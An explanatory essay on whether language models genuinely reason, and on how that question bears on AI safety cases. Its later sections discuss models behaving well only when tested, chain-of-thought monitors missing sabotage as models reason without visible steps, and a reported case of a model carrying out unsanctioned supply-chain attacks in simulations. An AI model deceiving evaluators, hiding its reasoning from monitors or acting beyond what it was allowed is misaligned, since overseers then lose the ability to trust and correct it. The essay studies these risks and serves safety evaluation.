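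The definition also seems both too narrow and too broad. It seems to exclude Claude's inference from Dallas to Texas to Austin, if that always takes the same two steps, even though the answer depended on the intermediate result. And Nwadike and colleagues list looking up a file on a computer as an example of search. By that standard, Block's machine would qualify if it went through its list until it found a match. They could reply that the entries it passes aren't concepts that connect the question to the answer, but then the definition would depend on that connection rather than on the variable number of steps.

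### New skills and predictable failures

François Chollet, who devised the original ARC puzzles, judges intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. He considers skill at a task weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training. If two models do equally well at an unfamiliar game, and one has practised on ten similar games and the other on a million, the first has shown more intelligence by his measure.

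This measure rules out Block's machine, which would appear to learn any game taught to it in conversation, but only because its list already contained the lesson. The main difficulty is that the measure requires knowing what went into a system, and outsiders don't know how many similar games the leading models practised on before they took ARC-AGI-3. Learning a skill is also different from using it, so a mathematician who was slow to learn algebra may now reason with it as well as anyone.

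Whatever reasoning is, the distinction between recall and general methods is also worth keeping for a practical reason, which is that it helps people decide which of a model's answers to check. A model that relies on stored answers fails on problems it hasn't seen, even short ones. A model with a general method that goes wrong in 2 percent of steps fails more often on longer problems, so it would solve 82 percent of ten-step problems but only 36 percent of fifty-step ones.

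But this argument supports drawing many distinctions rather than one. Describing Gemma-2-9B as recalling answers or as having a general method doesn't predict which base-8 sums it gets wrong. The useful prediction came from the more specific finding that it often fails to adjust the ordinary base-10 sum for base 8.

### Between recall and method

Even school addition combines recall with a procedure. A pupil memorizes the 100 sums of two digits and learns how to carry. A program could instead store all 10,000 sums up to 99 + 99 and add long numbers two digits at a time, carrying where necessary. Its table would be 100 times as large as the pupil's, but the carrying rule would still let it add numbers of any length. A large memory therefore doesn't show whether a system has only a lookup table or a general method.

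Other mechanisms fall in between, such as the overlapping partial rules that Llama3-8B uses for arithmetic. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) proposes a general description of this middle ground, in which models extrapolate from patterns in their training data, guided by the context in the prompt. It presents GPT-4's drop in base 9 as easy to explain this way. But the description may be too flexible, because it would fit a score of 20 percent as well as one of 80 percent. To make it testable, researchers would have to specify in advance how far a model can extrapolate.

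The difference between recall and method is still real. A table of 100 sums with no carrying rule is very far from a method that adds any two numbers. But many of the disputed systems lie somewhere between the two, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't show where.

### People and familiar content

People don't meet the strictest standards of reasoning either. An argument's validity depends only on its form, but its content affects how people judge it. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a classic experiment in which people accepted invalid arguments 90 percent of the time if the conclusion was believable.

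They also describe the Wason card task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and people must choose which to turn over to check the rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. Most people choose D and 3, but the correct answer is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule. In one study, fewer than half of mathematics students and professional mathematicians got such a task right. People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, which has the same logical form. Lampinen and colleagues found similar effects in several language models of the time, and suggest that abstract reasoning may be "a graded, content-sensitive capacity" in both people and models.

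*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) compared how 142 people and 46 language models chose between two ways to complete short stories about everyday situations. In one story, Ali turns on the stove. If the soup is on the stove, it gets warmer, and both people and models usually said so. If the soup is on the table, the expected answer is "colder", and both often got it wrong. In stories of this kind, people were right 92 percent of the time when the usual result followed and 79 percent of the time when a small change prevented it.

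Overall, people got 71 percent of the questions right, GPT-5.2 got 87 percent and DeepSeek-R1 got 90 percent. A smaller model, gemma-4-12b, got 61 percent, but its pattern of errors matched people's best. Its results correlated with human accuracy at 0.89 across 22 combinations of topic and question format. Carelessness doesn't fully explain the human errors, because people in a second group often repeated their mistakes when they saw the same question again.

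Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching. The evidence for people is indirect, since the researchers could alter neurons in the models but not in the participants, and two different processes can produce the same errors. Some expected answers are also debatable, since soup on a table near a hot stove might not cool much. But the experiment does undermine the common argument that a model doesn't reason if a one-word change makes it fail, because the same argument would apply to people.

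The best models may now be less affected by content than people are. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models on arguments such as "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk", which is valid but has a false conclusion. Accuracy when logic and belief agreed differed from accuracy when they conflicted by 46.9 percentage points for Llama 3.2 3B, but by only 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.8 for GPT-OSS-20B.

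The large gap is hard to interpret because most of the test's arguments had unbelievable or nonsense conclusions. Going by the published counts, a model that called every argument invalid would score 78 percent when logic and belief agreed and 26 percent when they conflicted, a gap of 52 points even though belief had no influence on its answers. The small gaps are more informative because the models that produced them were also among the most accurate. If genuine reasoning means reasoning independently of content, these models may be closer to it than the mathematicians who failed the card task.

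### Competence and performance

A model can also answer wrongly for reasons other than a lack of ability. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2023) found that Google's PaLM 2 models almost never answered "nothing follows", although that was correct for 37 of the 64 kinds of argument. On the other 27, the two largest models were more accurate than people. The low rate of "nothing follows" could reflect poor logic or a bias against that answer.

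Cognitive scientists separate competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a nervous student may perform badly despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers readily accept that a language model can perform well without competence, but neglect the possibility that a competent model can perform badly. In one of their examples, a model is asked which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". Models often do better if researchers skip the question and check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. The question tests whether a model can talk about grammar, which is a separate skill.

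One part of a model can also interfere with another. Millière and Rathkopf describe small models trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2. Such a model can develop a general method while memorized answers still worsen its results on new problems, until further training removes those answers. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites circuit research by Kim and colleagues, which found that models learn mechanisms for syllogistic reasoning that don't depend on content, but that their knowledge of the world interferes with these mechanisms.

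Researchers could excuse any failure by saying that the model has the competence but something else interfered. To avoid this, Millière and Rathkopf ask whether the failure comes from the parts of the system that normally produce its successes, and recommend looking inside the model to find out. That doesn't always help, because researchers have to decide what the skill includes before they can say what interfered with it. Millière and Rathkopf treat counting as a separate demand in the scrambled-alphabet puzzles, but one could equally say that following an unfamiliar order is what those puzzles test.

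Millière and Rathkopf also warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a method which differs from the human one can't be general. Nikankin and colleagues come close to this when they judge Llama's arithmetic against column addition, although they also had evidence that Llama's rules leave it prone to errors. The opposite mistake, which *Agentic Large Language Models* calls anthropomorphism, is seeing human-like abilities in a model too readily.

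Their own standard is whether a strategy is general and flexible. They say that a lookup table of sums isn't competence, because it can't handle new cases. But Block's machine never meets a new case in a conversation of an hour or less, so this standard rules it out only in longer conversations. Anyone who thinks the machine is unintelligent from the first minute needs a further condition on how it produces its replies.

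### Taking premises to support a conclusion

One such condition comes from the philosophy of inference. Boghossian (*What is inference?*, 2012) argues that a person who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of that. It isn't enough for one thought to cause another. Thinking "I am having so much fun" may always cause a depressed man to think "Yet there is so much suffering in the world", but he hasn't inferred the second thought from the first.

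If "taking" means having a belief about premises and conclusions, the condition seems too strict. A child playing hide-and-seek can work out where a friend isn't hiding without any concept of a premise. The condition may also lead to a regress, because applying the extra belief looks like another inference, which would need another belief. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, replies that taking can be tacit and rests on an intuition rather than an inference.

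He excludes machines, however, because we don't hold them responsible for their reasoning. This exclusion follows from his choice to study a kind of inference that he ties to responsibility from the start, so it isn't evidence about how any machine works. Other accounts require less. *Inferential transitions* argues that rules built into a system's architecture are enough for implicit taking, and Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, outlines an unreflective kind of taking in a discussion of both animals and people.

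None of the four tests measures taking, but an experiment could look for one of its effects. Someone who infers from last night's rain that the streets are wet should give up that conclusion on learning that a roof covers the streets. The depressed man would probably keep his second thought after any such correction. If a model withdrew its conclusions when it lost the support for them, and kept them when it learned something irrelevant, that would be evidence of something more than association, though it still wouldn't satisfy a philosopher who requires responsibility.

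### What kind of concept remains

"Reasoning" in its everyday sense is best understood as a cluster concept, a word for several features that usually occur together, at least in people. Nobody can remember a large part of the internet, so a person who solves many unfamiliar problems has probably worked them out, and can probably solve more the same way. These links are weaker in language models, which can store far more text and practise on far more problems than a person could.

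The features might still share a single cause. The best evidence would be that measures of origin, reach and process rise and fall together across models of similar size, but existing comparisons are too noisy to show whether they do. More data may not end the argument. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces disputes about pattern matching to deeper disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

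Researchers who study language models would therefore do better to replace "genuine reasoning" with narrower claims. They can still use "reasoning" loosely to mean working out an answer through intermediate results, but adding "genuine" gives a verdict without specifying which feature is missing. For Phi-2, the narrower claims would separately cover its exposure to GSM8K, its accuracy on fresh problems and its arithmetic. How it chose which calculations to do is still unknown.

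## Which safety arguments depend on the distinction

Vague claims about reasoning are most harmful when people use them to decide whether a model is safe. The standard tool for such decisions in safety engineering is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. The context matters because a model that is safe for homework questions may not be safe with access to a power company's network. A safety case states a claim, its premises and the evidence for each premise. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965. AI companies are newer to it, and in September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still called it an aspiration.

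*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of argument that a model won't cause some harm. An inability argument is that the model couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards. A control argument is that the safeguards would stop it. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause the harm but will consistently behave well. Any of these can include claims about reasoning, and the four arguments below do so in different ways.

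### "It only matches patterns, so it can't do serious harm"

This is an inability argument with two premises:

1. The model only matches patterns from its training text.
2. A system that only matches patterns can't plan or carry out a serious attack.

Apple's conclusion from GSM-Symbolic, that language models aren't capable of genuine logical reasoning, is close to the first premise. Published work on safety cases instead argues for inability by testing for the dangerous ability itself. In the template by Goemans and colleagues, for example, a developer shows that a model is no better than an apprentice at finding flaws in software. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected early safety cases to rely on inability, but only until models crossed the thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

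Failures under changed rules, or signs of recall inside the model, could support the first premise. None of the four working definitions supports the second premise, which is about how much pattern matching can achieve. That premise is doubtful even without tests, because many attacks aren't new. A model that has memorized how to break into an outdated server can use the same method on every server that nobody has updated.

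The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures the ability directly by letting models attack simulated company networks. Its hardest network, Zero Energy, has strong security and no deliberately planted way in, so a model can't succeed by recalling a published solution. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped its last run.

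The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which was the right way to test an inability argument, because that argument is about what a model can do without them. The result therefore doesn't show what a member of the public could do with the models. OpenAI had already reached a similar judgement in September, when its *Path to Astra* rated the model as "Critical" for cybersecurity. This rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

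The argument therefore fails for the Astra models. If they do more than match patterns, the first premise is false. If they only match patterns, the second premise is false, because matching patterns is enough to take over a well-secured network. The conclusion may still be true of a weaker model, but the evidence for it would be the model's failure on tests like this one.

### "It passed our tests, so it will work the same way in use"

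Passing a test says something about later use only with two further premises:

1. The tests resemble the cases that the model will meet in use.
2. The model behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it.

Feakins and colleagues think that many safety cases for AI come close to this argument, because they call a model safe when its developer can't find problems at release. They point out that in aviation, confidence comes from engineering decisions made throughout development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. The criticism is a little unfair to Goemans and colleagues, who say the developer has to defend the assumption that tests resemble the real world, and who also ask for monitoring after release. But their argument still depends heavily on that assumption.

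Fresh problems and perturbations both test the first premise, and the results are mixed. New names and numbers cost most models little on GSM-Symbolic, while irrelevant details cost some of them a great deal. Changed rules show how a good average can hide a weakness. Gemma-2-9B got 93 percent of base-8 sums right when the answer was the same as in base 10, but only about 15 percent when it was different. What it scores overall depends on the mix:

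accuracy in use = Σ (share of cases of each kind × accuracy on that kind).

Gemma scores about 85 percent when nine sums in ten have the same answer in both bases, but 54 percent when only half do. If a developer tested it on the first mix and released it into the second, accuracy would fall sharply even though the model had not changed. To avoid this, the developer needs to know which kinds of case matter and how common each will be, and can't learn either from a verdict on whether Gemma reasons.

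Even a perfect score on a representative test leaves room for rare failures. If a model passes *n* independent tests and fails none, its failure rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>,

with 95 percent confidence. This is roughly 3/*n*. After 1,000 passes the limit is 0.3 percent, which would still allow 3,000 failures in a million uses.

Perturbations can't establish the second premise, because the model is still being tested when the wording changes. Barez and colleagues warn that safety measures based on behaviour aren't robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing but has other aims. Internal evidence is more useful because it can reveal that a model has recognized a test even when the model doesn't mention this in its output.

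So the argument can work for a narrow task whose cases are well understood, such as sorting invoices, if the developer keeps checking after release. It is much weaker for a general-purpose agent, because nobody can list the situations the agent will encounter.

### "Its written reasoning shows why it acted"

Many developers read a model's chain of thought, or have another model read it, to catch harmful plans. The strong form of the argument for doing this assumes that:

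1. The written steps reflect the computation that led to the action.
2. Whoever reads the steps can recognize a harmful plan in them.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make a more cautious case in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They recommend monitoring chains of thought for signs of intent to misbehave, but alongside other methods, because some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and chains of thought may not remain monitorable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls the ability to monitor models a core part of the company's safety cases and says this monitoring has relied partly on chains of thought.

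The first premise requires the chain of thought to be faithful, which is different from being correct. Suppose an agent that has to free up disk space writes that the backups are only copies, so nobody needs them, and deletes them. The reasoning is bad, but it is faithful if those steps led to the deletion. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 was arithmetically correct but unfaithful, because it described a method Claude hadn't used. High accuracy on fresh or altered problems therefore can't support the first premise, which needs evidence from inside the model or from altering its written steps.

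Monitoring could work under a weaker assumption, that a model can't carry out a complicated harmful plan without writing some of it down. A chain of thought could then leave out a great deal and still reveal the plan. Whether this assumption holds depends on how much a model can work out without writing. In November 2026, OpenAI found that models whose pretraining makes them better at predicting text also tend to reason better without written steps. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that frontier models can increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

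Both results weaken the premise without making monitoring useless. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) treats monitorability as the degree to which a monitor can catch an agent doing something undesirable. To see why the degree matters, suppose one run in 100 involves sabotage and honest runs never look suspicious. If the written reasoning reveals 80 percent of the sabotage, finding nothing suspicious in a run's reasoning lowers the chance of sabotage from 1 percent to about 0.2 percent. If it reveals 20 percent, the chance falls only to about 0.8 percent.

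An openly written plan to cause harm is a good reason to stop a model in either case. But a transcript with nothing harmful in it is weak evidence that the model's motive is harmless, and that evidence will get weaker if models need to write out less of their reasoning.

### "It understands the principle, so its good conduct will carry over"

This is one way to argue that a model is trustworthy, and it needs three premises:

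1. The model's correct answers to moral questions show that it understands the principle behind them.
2. A model that understands the principle will recognize new cases where it applies.
3. The model will act on what it recognizes.

A developer could instead argue, without mentioning understanding, that a model is trustworthy because it has a long record of good conduct. This is a version of the argument from passing tests and has the same problems.

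The first premise is open to the same doubts as mathematics scores, because a model may have memorized the questions or may depend on their wording. There is much less research on moral questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* includes a small experiment with Moral Scenarios, part of the public multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. Each question describes two actions and asks which, if any, are clearly wrong. After GPT-4o rewrote the questions to describe people and things indirectly instead of naming them, the average accuracy of six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, fell by 19.8 percentage points, from 61.5 to about 41.6 percent.

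A model has to judge both actions correctly to get a question right. If the two judgements are independent, accuracy on a single action fell from about 78 percent (√0.615) to 65 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent.

The drop is large, but the evidence for it is limited. The percentages are consistent with six models each answering 16 questions, with 59 of 96 answers correct before the rewording and 40 after. If GPT-4o's rewording made just four questions unanswerable, that could explain all 19 lost answers. The average score on the original questions, across all subjects, is also 61.5 percent in one table and 66.0 percent in another, so the reported drops for individual subjects may be too large.

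The same study searched the web for copies of nine MMLU questions from each subject and flagged a question if the search results contained a good part of its wording and the correct answer. It flagged six of the nine philosophy questions and two of the nine on moral disputes, and it connects these figures with the drop on Moral Scenarios. But Moral Scenarios is a separate set of questions and isn't among the study's 15 most contaminated subjects, so the search can have flagged at most two of its nine questions. Finding a copy on the web also doesn't show that a model trained on it.

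The experiment is a reason to distrust scores on public moral tests, but it isn't good evidence that models fail to understand moral principles. A better test would combine rewording with small changes to the facts. If a woman takes a bicycle from outside a shop, a model's verdict shouldn't depend on her name, but it should change if the bicycle is hers.

None of these tests addresses the third premise, because they measure answers instead of actions. AISI has measured actions more directly, and reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install.

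The same model could also give good answers and act badly. Suppose a model says, when asked, that slipping malicious code into a stranger's software is wrong, but does it anyway in the middle of a long task. It may not have connected the principle with its task, which would contradict the second premise, or it may have made the connection and still inserted the code, which would contradict the third. Either way, its answer to the moral question would have predicted its conduct poorly.

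### Repairing an inability argument

Before the Zero Energy test, someone might have argued that GPT-5.6 Sol can't take over a well-secured company network because it doesn't genuinely reason. The test lets us replace the claim about genuine reasoning with something measurable.

Suppose that Sol made 12 attempts, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, and failed them all. The formula for rare failures also works for rare successes, and it puts the upper limit on Sol's success rate at 22 percent. The repaired claim would be:

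"With its cyber safeguards off, no human help, and the tools, starting access and computing budget used in the test, GPT-5.6 Sol takes over Zero Energy in at most 22 percent of attempts, with 95 percent confidence."

The margin shows that this claim is weaker than it sounds. An attacker can try more than once, and the cost may be low. Thesis9 puts the computing cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest successful run at about $50. The table shows how the limits depend on the number of failed test runs if attempts are independent.

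| Test runs, all failed | Upper limit for one attempt | Upper limit for at least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 92% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 39% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10% |

Twelve failures would therefore give almost no assurance if an attacker could try ten times. To use the claim in a safety case, the developer would have to run many more tests or limit how many times an attacker can try, and such a limit is a form of control.

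The claim also does not yet cover real networks. Goemans and colleagues would add an explicit assumption that the test represents the real task well enough. For an inability argument, the test should be no harder than the real task, so the lack of a security team helps the argument. A model that can't take over an unwatched network is unlikely to take over a similar one that people are defending. But Zero Energy is a single network, and repeating the test on it reveals little about others, just as many versions of one GSM-Symbolic question reveal little about other questions.

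Tests on many targets help with this. The security company Irregular runs FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the share solved at each difficulty level.

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

A corrected claim about a current model could start with "GPT-6 Astra can't solve Elite challenges." It would also need the number of challenges and attempts, since zero successes out of five is much weaker evidence than zero out of 500.

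Any such claim also needs an expiry date. The claim about Sol is false for GPT-6 Astra, which solved Zero Energy in every completed run. AISI also tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that projection too. If a dangerous task were four times as long as anything a model could do, models would catch up in 16 months by the first estimate and in about nine by the second.

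### Forecasting failures in new situations

Defenders of the broad distinction reasonably reply that a bounded claim, though more precise, covers only the conditions of the test, and many of the worst accidents would happen in situations that nobody tested. To predict what a model will do there, they argue, people need some general idea of how it works. A model that mostly recalls solutions should fail in unfamiliar situations, while one that reasons should cope.

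The reply is right that tests alone can't cover new situations, and the evidence partly supports its prediction. GPT-4 did worse in rare number bases than in common ones, and every language model in the chess study played worse as the positions became less familiar. But the useful predictor in these studies was the familiarity of the task, which is a matter of degree and varies from problem to problem. Knowing how common each base is in text would have helped predict which bases GPT-4 would do worst in, whereas calling it a reciter would not.

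The distinction can also give false reassurance. People who conclude that a model only recites may underestimate its ability to carry out unfamiliar attacks. Zero Energy had no planted route, yet the Astra models found ways in. Reasoning also doesn't guarantee sensible behavior in new situations, since a model can reason well about how to complete a task that it should have refused.

More specific measures have a mixed record too. AISI projected slower progress than occurred, and GPT-6 Astra solved a larger share of Irregular's Hard challenges than of its Medium ones. But a wrong numerical forecast can be corrected. It is much harder to say what result would refute the claim that a model "doesn't really reason", because its defenders can attribute any success to familiar patterns in the training data.

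Researchers could test whether the distinction helps predict which new tasks a model will fail. They would give forecasters the model's past scores and an estimate of how familiar each task is to it. Half the forecasters would also see experts' judgment, based on earlier tests, of whether the model reasons or recites. If that half made better predictions, the broad distinction would deserve a place in safety arguments.
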